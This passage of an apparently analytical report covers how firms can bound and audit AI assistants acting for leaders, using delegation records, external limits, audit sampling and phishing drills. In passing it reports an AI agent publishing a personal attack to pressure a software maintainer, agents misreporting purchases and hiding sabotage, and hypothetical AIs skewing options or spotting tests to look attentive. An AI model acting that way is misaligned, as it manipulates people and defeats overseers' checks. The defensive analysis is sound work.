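Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident. A volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a code change proposed by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack to pressure him into reversing the decision. Neither Cass nor this agent sent an employee an order in a leader's name, so the closest evidence for that problem still comes from simulations. But both cases show that an agent with an ordinary task can send messages that nobody asked for.

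### Separate identities and recorded limits

A company can make an assistant's authority visible and keep it small with five steps:

1. Give each agent its own account and signing key, and remove any permission to send as the leader. If the agent serves two leaders, give it a separate identity for each.
2. Have the leader sign a delegation that states what the agent may order, up to what amount and until when. Keep it where employees can read it and the agent cannot change it.
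3. Label messages that an agent sends. The mail server should add the label automatically to everything from the agent's account, so that the agent cannot leave it off.
4. Keep logs that the agent cannot edit. The mail and payment systems should write the entries themselves, including which delegation the agent relied on and what it had read before acting.
5. Send anything outside the delegation to a person for fresh approval. The leader approves the specific order with her own signing device, which shows the amount and payee.

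The label should state who sent the message and whether the leader reviewed it, as in "Sent by an AI assistant under delegation 12; the chief executive has not reviewed this message". A label that mentions only the use of AI would soon appear on most of the company's mail, including messages that the chief executive had read carefully. A missing label does not show that a message is genuine, since an impostor would leave it off.

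The logs matter because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong, and a bank's record does not depend on that account. The Andon Labs agent recorded purchases it had not made, and in the simulation, Gemini left its sabotage out of its first summary.

The limits also have to be enforced outside the AI model. An assistant told to "never pay more than $10,000" may follow that rule nearly every time, but someone could get it to break the rule through persistence or prompt injection. A payment system that rejects larger orders from the assistant's account enforces the limit regardless of what the model does.

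### One delegation record and three instructions

The manufacturer might use a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Delegation 12 |
| Agent | Purchasing assistant, identified by the fingerprint of its signing key |
| Acts for | Chief executive |
| May do | Order payments to listed suppliers under existing contracts, using the accounts on file |
| Limits | $10,000 per payment and $40,000 per calendar month |
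| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027, unless revoked earlier |
| May not do | Add or change a payee, give anyone access to a system, demand secrecy or pass its powers to another agent |
| Outside these limits | Chief executive approves the specific order with her own device |
| Signed by | Chief executive, with a copy held by the chief lawyer |

On 8 December, the assistant orders a payment of $8,400 to the company's packaging supplier. The signature matches the assistant's key, and the delegation is still in force. The supplier is on the list, the payment falls under an existing contract, and the account number matches the one on file. The order raises the assistant's total payments for the month from $26,000 to $34,400. The finance director can pay without calling anyone. The chief executive authorized orders like this one, though she may never have seen it.

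On 15 December, the assistant orders another payment to the same supplier, for $9,200. The order passes every check except the monthly limit, because it would bring the month's total to $43,600. The payment system holds it for the chief executive's approval. Before she approves it, someone should find out why spending has risen. The supplier may have had a busy month, or the assistant may have split one large purchase into several small ones.

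On 16 December, the assistant orders the $2 million deposit on the second factory and adds, "The chief executive approved this in a meeting this morning." The signature is valid, but it proves only that the order came from the assistant. The payee is not on the list and the amount is 200 times the limit. The assistant's report of an approval could come from a mistaken transcript or an injected instruction. The finance director needs an order signed with the chief executive's own key. For a sum this large, he should also ring her personal mobile, using the number on his printed card.

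The record limits the damage an assistant can do if it goes wrong. Over the record's three months, the assistant can order at most $120,000 in payments, and only to known suppliers at accounts on file. This makes theft difficult unless an attacker has already changed one of those accounts. The assistant could still waste money within these limits by ordering boxes the company does not need, so someone has to compare its purchases with the company's needs from time to time.

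The finance director's software must also check the current list of delegations each time it receives an instruction. If the chief executive revokes the assistant's delegation on 10 December, the assistant's signature will still be valid on 15 December, but the assistant will no longer have authority.

### Standards for agent identity

As of late 2026, standards bodies are still working out how an agent should prove who it is and what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for a NIST project on the subject. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft addresses how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems and act with limited supervision. The draft received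 more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. The draft is a plan for adapting existing identity systems, not a finished standard that companies can adopt.

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, is working on the same problem. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) reports that in March the foundation sent NIST its analysis of threats to agents. Olivier, writing on the foundation's website, describes working drafts of authorization standards and a programme to certify products that follow them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open industry project, is developing an Open Delegation and Identity Standard, which it says would give agents cryptographic identities that work across different organizations' systems.

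CoSAI's standard would extend existing ones, including OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth permission might allow an assistant to send mail from the chief executive's account, but it would not normally set business limits, such as allowing the assistant to order boxes but not buy a factory. A company therefore needs its own record of these limits, even if its software handles technical permissions well.

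*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, lists consent fatigue among several open problems. An agent that works quickly can ask for so many approvals that people stop considering them. Narrower delegations make this worse because more orders fall outside them. The manufacturer could track how many requests the chief executive gets each week and adjust the limits if she gets too many to read.

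In recursive delegation, one agent instructs another. The chief executive's assistant might instruct a travel agent's AI to book a trip, and that system might instruct a third one to pay. The third system must verify whose authority it is using and whether the earlier agents could pass it on. One approach is to attach the whole chain of delegations to the request and let each agent pass on only part of its authority. Delegation 12 avoids the problem by banning onward delegation, but that would be impractical for many tasks.

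If the same AI assistant drafts the chief executive's orders and summarizes them for the finance director, one error or injected instruction can affect both the order and the director's check of it. Giving the assistant a separate identity for each person would not prevent this, so the company may have to use different systems for the two jobs.

Organizations also struggle to tell a user's own actions from those of an agent acting for them, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. Current systems cannot properly track an agent that switches between acting for a user and acting on its own. If an assistant runs on the chief executive's laptop while she is logged in, the mail server may record its actions as hers. Giving the assistant its own account does not help if it can still use her open session, so the company should run it on a separate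 machine, where it cannot reach her logins or signing device.

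## Checking that the leader made the decision

Neither a callback nor a signature can reveal that an AI system's judgment has replaced the leader's. The chief executive may sign the $2 million factory order on her own device and state its details correctly by telephone. But she may have learned those details an hour earlier from an AI-written summary and approved the purchase because of the recommendation in it.

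### A standard for a leader's own decision

A company can treat a decision as the leader's own if she meets four conditions:

- **She knew the main terms.** For the factory, these are the price, the seller, what the deposit commits the company to and whether it can get the money back.
- **She saw alternatives.** She had at least one other realistic option, such as a second site or waiting a year, in enough detail to choose it.
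- **She could have refused.** She had time to say no, and nothing would go out without her approval. An order that the software sends at 5 p.m. unless she objects fails this condition.
- **She can give reasons without the system's help.** She can explain the choice in her own words, away from a screen. The reasons needn't be original, or even good.

Under this standard, an AI system may suggest the factory, collect the figures and draft the order. A foolish decision can also meet the standard. A delegation record is enough for a routine payment, so the company could reserve the standard for decisions that are large or hard to undo, including changes to its own approval rules.

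Anyone with access to the software can check whether an order goes out by default. The other conditions concern what the leader knew and thought, which is much harder to check afterwards.

### The dispute over President Biden's autopen

The best-documented dispute of this kind is about human aides. At the end of President Joe Biden's term in January 2025, his staff widely used an autopen, a machine that copies a person's signature onto a document, to sign pardons and other acts of clemency. Republicans later argued that aides had exercised his authority.

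*Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that a president may direct a subordinate to put the president's signature on a bill. The office's lawyers stress that they are not suggesting the president may delegate the decision to approve the bill. They rely partly on old English cases, including one from 1701 in which a judge held that a man could orally authorize someone to sign a bill of exchange in his name.

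In October 2025, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee released a staff report on the Biden White House's use of the autopen. The committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) summarizes the findings. The majority concluded that aides had hidden Biden's mental and physical decline, exercised presidential authority without his direct authorization and failed to document decisions properly. *Oversight Committee Urges DOJ To Probe And 'Void' Pardons* (2025), from the conservative outlet The Federalist, quotes the report at length. The majority considered autopen actions void unless they had "contemporaneous, written approval traceable to the president's own consent". It noted that senior officials did not know who operated the autopen, and that Justice Department lawyers had questioned whether Biden knew about some clemency recipients'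 violent records.

Biden had already rejected the charge, telling the New York Times in July 2025, "I made every decision" (Axios, *Biden defends frequent autopen use at end of term*, 2025). He said he had used the autopen because so many people were receiving clemency. In a reply to the majority's report, House Oversight Democrats (2025) said that no witness had supported the claim that staff used the autopen without Biden's knowledge. They quoted testimony from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, that Biden questioned staff until he reached the limits of their knowledge, so that he could judge how far to trust their advice.

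The majority's evidence was mostly about poor procedure. Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, found that the report gave no concrete instance of a policy enacted without Biden's knowledge. The aides' denials are not conclusive either, because anyone who had misused the president's signature would have a strong reason to deny it. Three of the 14 witnesses, including Biden's doctor, declined to answer, citing their Fifth Amendment right not to testify against themselves. Their silence left gaps in the testimony but is not evidence of guilt.

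President Trump announced in November 2025 that he was terminating Biden's executive actions signed by autopen, and the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump’s Termination of Biden Executive Actions* (2025) welcomed this. The announcement isn't evidence of who made the decisions, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders no matter who signed them. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites a source who said in March 2026 that federal prosecutors had dropped a criminal investigation because they found no legal basis for taking it further. FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) cites other sources who said the investigation was still open.

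### What the pardon emails could show

The House Oversight Committee's *Zients Transcript* (2025), an interview with Biden's last chief of staff, Jeff Zients, describes in unusual detail how one set of decisions reached the autopen. At 10:28 p.m. on 19 January 2025, Biden's last night in office, an aide, Rosa Po, emailed the staff secretary's office. She wrote that Biden had met with five named aides that day and decided to pardon several people, including five of his relatives.

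Someone replied from Zients's account to approve the use of the autopen, ending the email "Thanks, JZ". Zients told the committee that he believed Po had written it. He was at home at the time, and he assumed that Reed and the White House counsel, Ed Siskel, had walked back from the meeting and told Po the result. She rang him, he approved, and she sent the email from his account, as she sometimes did. He knew of no way for staff to tell her emails from his own, but he insisted that she would never have sent one without his approval.

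Zients did not call Reed or Siskel to confirm what Biden wanted. When asked about this, he said it would not have been necessary. Calling either man would have taken a few minutes and removed one intermediary between Zients and Biden, though it would not have confirmed the decision with Biden himself.

Earlier documents had recommended stricter practice. A memo from January 2021 ruled out verbal authorizations for the signature pen as a matter of course, and a draft from the next month recommended that Biden sign pardon letters by hand. Zients, who became chief of staff two years later, regarded these documents as guidance and said a good process was in place when he arrived.

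The table applies the four conditions to these pardons.

| Condition | Evidence that Biden met it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the main terms | Po's email lists the recipients and, for his relatives, the period covered | Po was apparently not in the meeting |
| Saw alternatives | Zients recalled several meetings about the family pardons | He could not recall a briefing or decision memo on them |
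| Could have refused | According to the email, Biden withdrew his approval of another pardon | This comes from the same second-hand account |
| Can give reasons | Biden publicly defended the decisions in July 2025 | The committee never questioned him |

The withdrawn pardon is probably the most useful detail, because a president who approved whatever aides put in front of him would have been less likely to change his mind. That detail would be much stronger evidence if it came from Biden's own notes.

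The most direct way to test Biden's reasons was to ask him, but KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that the committee did not subpoena him. The committee's evidence from the meeting was also incomplete. Of the five aides Po apparently meant, Reed and Steve Ricchetti answered questions, Annie Tomasini and Anthony Bernal declined to, and Siskel is not on the committee's list of witnesses.

Missing paperwork is weak evidence that someone other than the president decided. With about 16 hours left in office and few remaining staff, the White House might have skipped a memo whether or not he had decided. Complete paperwork would also have been limited evidence. The White House's decision memos had boxes marked "approve", "reject", "approve as amended" and "discuss", and a tick in the "approve" box would not have shown that the president had read the pages below it.

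Poor records also make an order harder to carry out. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of Biden's clemency grants. Their confusion suggests a hurried process, but not that someone other than Biden made the choices.

An AI assistant in a company could hold Po's position, passing on decisions from meetings and approving them from a senior manager's account. Its logs might be more complete than an aide's memory. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they create records automatically, and proposes that governments keep logs of their AI use as official records. Such logs could show which documents the assistant gave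 a leader and how long she had them open, but not whether she had considered them.

### How readily people accept AI advice

A leader can read a recommendation carefully and still accept a bad one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a course in using AI and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others.

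Experience makes people less likely to be misled by an AI system's errors, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

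Executives appear to be susceptible too. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed the question with colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT before forecasting again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the discussion group. The study tested accuracy on only one share over one month, so a sudden rise in the price might have reversed that result. The added confidence is more worrying for a board, because the board may mistake a leader's confidence for careful thought.

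None of these experiments reproduces a factory purchase, which might take months and involve lawyers, bankers and a site visit. The doctors and radiologists were also judging cases in their own field, while a chief executive often has to approve proposals about tax or software that she could not assess on her own.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose the chief executive accepts 98 of 100 proposals from her AI system. She may have an excellent adviser that made two mistakes, both of which she caught, or she may be approving proposals unread and refusing two at random to look attentive. If exactly two proposals are bad, random refusals have only a 4% chance of hitting either of them, so which two she refused is strong evidence of whether she reviewed the proposals. This test requires someone to identify the bad proposals independently.

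The leader's approval rate could also be high because the assistant has learned what she likes and proposes what she would have chosen anyway.

Approval times can show that a leader did not read orders carefully. If she approves forty orders of 200 words each, reading them at 250 words a minute would take 32 minutes. If she approves them all in six minutes, she did not read most of them. Taking an hour is only weak evidence that she read them, because she might have left the page open during lunch. Amendments and requests for more information give the board better evidence than approvals that she made the decisions, provided the assistant didn't write those too.

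### Deciding before the advice arrives

To separate the leader's view from the AI system's, the company can ask her to record hers before she opens the system's recommendation on the factory. She writes down which site she prefers, why, and what would change her mind. She keeps the note on paper or gives it to the company's chief lawyer. If she later changes her choice, she adds a sentence explaining what persuaded her.

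*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found some support for this in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. People relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when the design made them think before accepting a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first, than when it simply showed the suggestion and an explanation. They liked these designs less. The executives in the Nvidia experiment had also made a forecast before consulting ChatGPT, so recording a view does not stop the advice from making it worse, but it does let the board see the change.

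The method fails if the AI system has shaped the question. If the system chose which three sites to present, it made much of the decision before the chief executive wrote anything. She may also write a few words just to satisfy the rule, or stick with a poor first idea because she has written it down.

A meeting without AI assistance tests whether people can argue about the decision themselves. For example, the chief executive and her senior staff leave their devices outside and spend an hour discussing whether to buy the factory. However, they may all have read the same AI-written briefing, and then they will repeat its arguments and feel reassured that they agree. At least one person should therefore read only original documents beforehand, such as the surveyor's report and the seller's contract.

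### Planted proposals

The board can also test the leader's attention by planting a few proposals that the leader should refuse. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. For the manufacturer, a planted proposal might recommend a supplier whose price is 20% above a rival quote on the next page.

Suppose an attentive chief executive refuses 90% of such proposals, while one who reads only half of her orders refuses 45%. If three proposals are planted, the attentive executive would refuse all three about 73% of the time and the inattentive one about 9%, so three refusals are about eight times as likely from the attentive executive. She would fail to refuse any of them only once in a thousand tests, compared with about one in six for the inattentive executive.

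Before the board tests the leader with deliberately flawed proposals, it needs her general consent, and the payment system has to block any that she approves. The tests should be rare, or she will waste time looking for them. The flaws should test her judgement, not just her proofreading, so a misspelled name is not enough.

If the AI system sorts the leader's incoming papers, it may recognize a proposal planted to test her and flag it. She would then score perfectly without reading anything else. The chair of the board could hand her some planted proposals on paper, but she might guess why those had arrived differently.

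### A second system and questions from the board

A company can buy advice from a second supplier's AI system and compare it with the advice from its own. If the two disagree, the chief executive has something specific to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is sound, because both models may have been trained on much of the same text. If both are given the same folder of documents, they will also both miss a site that is not in it. If a leader simply does whatever two of three systems recommend, the decision is more automated than it was with one system.

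Questioning her face to face is probably the board's best test of whether she can give reasons for the decision. Besides its merits, the directors should ask which site came second, what would have made her choose it, which figure she trusted least, and who argued against buying. Someone who has memorized a summary may find these questions hard, although an assistant could predict them and coach her beforehand. An articulate leader can also invent good reasons after the event, and some thoughtful leaders are bad at explaining themselves.

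The directors can question human advisers separately and compare their answers. They can also test advisers to the limits of their knowledge, as Reed describes Biden doing, but this may work less well on an AI system, which can give a fluent answer to nearly any question. Asking for the original document behind an answer is safer than asking the system how sure it is.

### The case for accountability

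A reasonable objection to all this is that leaders have always relied on advisers. Few chief executives could draw up their company's accounts, yet they sign them and take responsibility for them. On this view, an order has authority because the leader answers for it, wherever the idea came from. If an order became invalid whenever the person who gave it had not thought hard enough, employees couldn't safely obey anyone, and political opponents could attack almost any decision.

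The records of both recent presidents give this view some support. House Oversight Democrats point out that Trump pardoned more than 1,500 people as a group over the attack on the Capitol, and that he said evaluating them individually would be "very, very cumbersome". A leader who decides on a rule has still made a decision if she knows what the rule covers. The four conditions then apply to the rule. If staff or software add someone the rule does not cover, that is closer to alteration.

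A leader can defer almost entirely to one trusted person's opinion and still meet the standard, as long as the leader knows the terms and could say no. A draft White House memo from 2024 stated that in an earlier round of clemency, the vice president's approval had been "sufficient to obtain" Biden's. Zients disputed the implication. He testified that Biden had wanted Kamala Harris's view because of her experience as an attorney general, and had then made the decision himself.

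The finance director should therefore carry out a lawful, authenticated order even if he suspects that the chief executive gave it little thought. He can raise his suspicion with the chair. The board, which can remove the chief executive, should judge whether she is really making the decisions.

Accountability works only if the people who enforce it can see what went wrong. A board can dismiss a human adviser, and rival advisers have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. But if one AI system advises the chief executive and also prepares the board's papers, the directors may hold that executive responsible for a failure and appoint a successor who relies on the same system. The law or the company's own rules also require a particular person to make some decisions, and accepting blame afterwards doesn't meet that requirement.

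### When the AI shapes what everyone knows

Suppose the AI system leaves a cheaper factory site out of every document it prepares. The chief executive compares the three sites in the documents, writes down her reasons and chooses one. Her colleagues agree in a meeting without devices. A second AI system, reading the same files, recommends the same site. The directors question her for an hour and find her answers excellent. She appears to meet all four conditions, even though the first system controlled which options she saw.

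Somebody could catch this omission with information that never passed through the system. A director could call two property agents, or an employee could compare a random sample of original documents with their summaries. These checks get harder if the system also filters incoming mail, because the cheaper seller's offer may never reach a person, and nobody would then have a reason to look for it.

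A slight bias is harder still to detect. Suppose a company holds 100 close contests between two equally good suppliers, and the system's wording sways enough of them that one supplier wins 55. That supplier would win 55 or more by chance about 18% of the time, so the result would not justify an accusation. Each award would also look sensible on its own, and the people who made it would honestly say the decision was theirs.

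## Auditing past instructions, running drills and responding to doubt

Most of the checks described so far happen before anyone carries out an order. If an AI system has been sending false orders for months, the manufacturer's staff have already obeyed them and regard them as ordinary business. To find the false orders, someone has to go back through past orders and ask the leaders whether they gave each one.

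### Asking leaders about a random sample

Financial auditors do something similar when they write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe. The current US standard is *AS 2310*, issued by the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and makes the auditor responsible for choosing the items, sending the requests and receiving the answers. Writing about an earlier version, The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, explained that direct contact reduces the risk of someone intercepting or altering the letters. The PCAOB doesn't accept silence as sufficient evidence on its own. By the same reasoning, if a company emails its chief executive a list of orders and gets no reply, the silence is only weak evidence that the orders were genuine.

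The manufacturer could adapt the method as follows:

1. Someone outside the finance and IT departments, such as the company's outside auditor, lists the instructions that staff carried out over the past year. The list should start from what actually happened, such as payments on the bank's own statements and accounts that gained new access, because an AI system could delete a false order from the company's log.
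2. The auditor picks orders at random, using dice or a computer that has never been on the company's network.
3. The auditor prints the text of each order from a record held outside the main systems.
4. The auditor shows the text to the leader in person, with no devices or assistants in the room. The auditor asks whether she issued it and whether the payee, amount and conditions are what she intended.

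Let p be the share of orders that are false, d the chance that the review recognizes a false order when it comes up, and n the number of orders in the sample. Each order drawn has a p × d chance of exposing a false one, so the chance of missing every false order is

(1 − p × d)ⁿ.

If 1% of orders are false and the leaders recognize all of them, this chance falls below 5% at n = 299. If they recognize only half, n must be 598. At a minute per order, checking them takes about five or ten hours, which several leaders can share.

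Auditors call this discovery sampling. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes it as a way to find out whether a rare error or fraud exists at all. Even when a sample of 300 contains no errors, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit of 1.0% for the error rate. If the manufacturer carried out 12,000 orders in the year, up to about 120 could still be false.

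The auditor can estimate d by mixing in some invented orders that nobody carried out. If the chief executive disowns 14 of 20, d is about 0.7 and the sample needs 427 orders. Some of the invented orders should be real ones with a single detail changed, because an altered account number is probably harder to spot than an order she never gave. Without this test, the auditor could badly underestimate the risk of missing every false order. If there is an even chance that she confirms every order she is shown, that risk is at least 50%, however large the sample.

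Leaders also forget orders they did give. If they wrongly disown 3% of real orders, a sample of 299 will produce about nine false alarms. The auditor can check each one against the callback record, the signed copy and the memory of whoever carried it out. Like a callback, the review doesn't detect substitution, so the auditor could also ask the leader to explain her reasons for a few of the larger orders.

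### Why rare, large orders need a full review

Suppose only one of the 12,000 orders was false, and it sent $2 million to a thief. A random sample of 299 has about a 2.5% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to draw 11,400. Financial auditors have the same difficulty. A National Academies account of statistical methods in auditing notes that errors can be so rare that a sample contains few or none.

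The auditor should review every order that was very large or hard to undo, and every order that changed an approval rule or gave a person or system new access. Reviewing 40 such orders at three minutes each would take two hours. The auditor can check a random sample of the rest. PCAOB's *AS 2315* requires professional judgement even in statistical sampling, and here the auditor needs much of that judgement to decide which orders are too important to leave to a random sample.

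### Warning signs in the records

Some patterns in the records justify an early review. Each also has an innocent explanation, which is usually the right one.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| More exceptions to procedure | A real emergency, or a rule that never worked well | Ask each person named as approving an exception whether they did |
| A leader's contact details have changed | A new telephone or a move | Ring the old number, or ask the leader in person |
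| A leader is reachable only online | Travel, illness or remote working | Send a colleague who knows the leader to visit |
| Orders keep widening an AI system's access | The system is useful and has new tasks | Ask which task needs the access and who first proposed it |
| Orders went out while the leader was asleep or on a plane | Scheduled messages, or an assistant acting under a delegation | Compare them with the delegation record |

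A single sign proves little, since many honest executives work remotely for months. The auditor should look for several signs that began at about the same time, especially if the exceptions and the new access benefit the same system. An AI system could make these changes slowly, so it helps to compare this quarter with the same quarter a year ago, as well as this month with last month.

Asking to meet is an easy test. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) mentions a job applicant in Japan who was suspected of using a deepfake and withdrew when the employer required attendance in person. Later checks linked the applicant's claimed identity to a real executive. A travelling leader may have good reason to decline one meeting, but someone should investigate if she avoids every meeting for three months.

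Junior staff may notice these signs first and say nothing. The law firm Skadden's briefing *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams* (2026) points out that strict hierarchies and the instinct to defer discourage employees from double-checking a superior's orders. Staff therefore need to be able to raise suspicions with someone who does not report to the leader in question.

### Whether training and simulated attacks work

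Companies often try to train staff with simulated phishing emails, showing a training page to anyone who clicks the link. The evidence that this works is weak. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomized experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organization, in which 19,789 employees were sent simulated emails over eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after clicking, while a control group saw only an error message.

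The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

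Part of the reason is that people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho, Mirian and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because employees who finished a static page showed no similar benefit.

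*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported an earlier experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. This kind of training did not make staff more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, but Ho, Mirian and colleagues summarize it as showing that trained employees did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit may come from reminding employees that the threat exists.

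*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner, where anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the study describes no untrained control group, and the success rates of its emails ranged from zero to 36%, so a change in which emails were sent could explain part of the fall.

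Simulations can also increase the clicking they are meant to reduce. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking on one simulated email made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next, possibly because nothing bad had happened after the first click. Training pages that appealed to emotion or explicitly asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

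Getting employees to report suspicious messages may be a better aim for training than getting them to resist every one. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could reveal a new phishing campaign quickly, and that staff kept reporting over long periods. In the university data, people reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, if an impostor contacts 20 employees who act independently, there is about a 69% chance that at least one will report it. Colleagues are unlikely to report an impostor who contacts only the finance director.

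### Simulated telephone calls

Email phishing tests reveal little about how staff respond to phone calls. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that voice phishing overtook email phishing in 2025 as a way into organizations' systems. U.S. Bank advises businesses to run periodic drills that include a simulated suspicious call.

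Few companies seem to do this. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that simulated attacks by telephone and text message had a 40% higher median success rate than those by email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement by a company that sells such simulations, gives the rates as 2% for telephone and text message and 1.4% for email, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The comparison is based on 35 campaigns, and Verizon's team wrote that they had struggled to find companies running them.

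Warnings had a much larger effect in an experiment with an AI caller. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an AI system telephone 240 volunteers playing employees of a fictional company. The system obtained sensitive information from 77% of those given no warning and 33% of those given the strongest one. But the warnings were part of the experiment, and the volunteers had no real work to distract them. An accountant who took a course last spring may behave more like the hospital staff. A third of those given the strongest warning still gave the information away, so the manufacturer still needs its payment limits.

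### Measuring a drill with 20 fake orders

A click rate is a poor measure for a company worried about false orders. The manufacturer needs to know whether anyone carried out the false order and how many genuine orders its checks delayed. Ho, Khushu and Raza propose measures for this. Their paper has no experimental data, but a company can use the measures now.

Suppose the manufacturer's audit committee runs a drill over three months. With the leaders' consent, testers send 20 fake orders in the leaders' names, some by email and some by telephone in a cloned voice. The payment system is set to stop any money from leaving. The committee also follows 200 real orders, including urgent and confidential ones. Without these real orders, staff could get a perfect score by refusing everything that sounds urgent.

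Staff recognize 18 of the 20 fakes, one of them only after releasing the payment, and never notice the other two. They wrongly hold up ten of the 200 real orders. A routine callback on a large payment does not count as a hold-up, because the rules require it.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prevention rate | Share of fake orders stopped before anyone complies | 17 of 20, or 85% |
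| Benign pass-through rate | Share of real orders that proceed without unnecessary intervention | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Precision | Share of interventions that concern fake orders | 18 of 28, or 64% |
| Decision margin | Time of the decision minus time of the intervention | Positive in 17 cases, negative in one |

If an employee could have released a payment at 3:10 p.m. and a callback exposed the fraud at 3:02, the margin is eight minutes. The fake order that staff recognized 15 minutes after paying has a margin of minus 15 minutes and counts as a failure.

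The precision of 64% would be much lower in ordinary business, where fake orders are far rarer than the one in 11 used in the drill. If one order in 2,000 is false and staff perform as they did in the drill, only about 0.9% of their interventions will involve a false order. Among urgent, confidential orders to pay a new account, where perhaps one in 50 is false, the figure is about 27%. Ho, Khushu and Raza therefore want anyone who reports precision to state the assumed share of attacks. They also warn that testing with deliberately difficult real orders will make the pass-through rate look worse than it is in normal business.

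With only 20 fakes sent and 17 stopped, the true prevention rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. Some of the fakes would have failed even without the new procedure. To estimate how many, the committee could send another 20 to a randomly chosen group of staff who have not yet adopted the procedure. If that group stops 11, the procedure would appear to raise the prevention rate by 30 percentage points, although a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the procedure had no effect.

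To simulate an attack by an AI system inside the company, the committee can give the testers control of the mail system, staff directory and call forwarding for ten of the fake instructions. If staff stop all ten ordinary fakes but only seven of these, the callback procedure probably depends on systems an insider could control. The committee should keep its plan on paper, because an AI system that read it might warn staff or behave unusually well during the test.

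Staff should report every suspicious order, even if they think it is a drill. Otherwise, a real attack could go unreported because staff assume it is a drill. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their drill results would not affect their jobs, which probably makes people more willing to admit mistakes. Showing people a page about their mistake may not be enough. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, clicking a phishing link once raised the chance of clicking again more among employees who engaged with the training page than among those who dismissed it. An employee who pays a fake order in a drill could instead practise the correct callback the same day, although the study did not test this.

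### What to do when authority is in doubt

Suppose the chief executive tells the auditor that she never gave an order that went out in her name in November. The company doesn't yet know whether she has forgotten it, somebody stole a password, or an AI system has been sending orders for months. Fortune's *Boards aren’t ready for the AI age* (2026) reports that only 32% of executives believe their organizations are prepared for a deepfake incident. A company could agree on these steps in advance and keep them on paper:

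1. **Hold irreversible actions.** Staff stop payments to new payees, deletions, dismissals and new grants of access. Wages, safety work and routine supplies continue. Two named people can start the hold, and it ends after 48 hours unless the board's representatives renew it in person.
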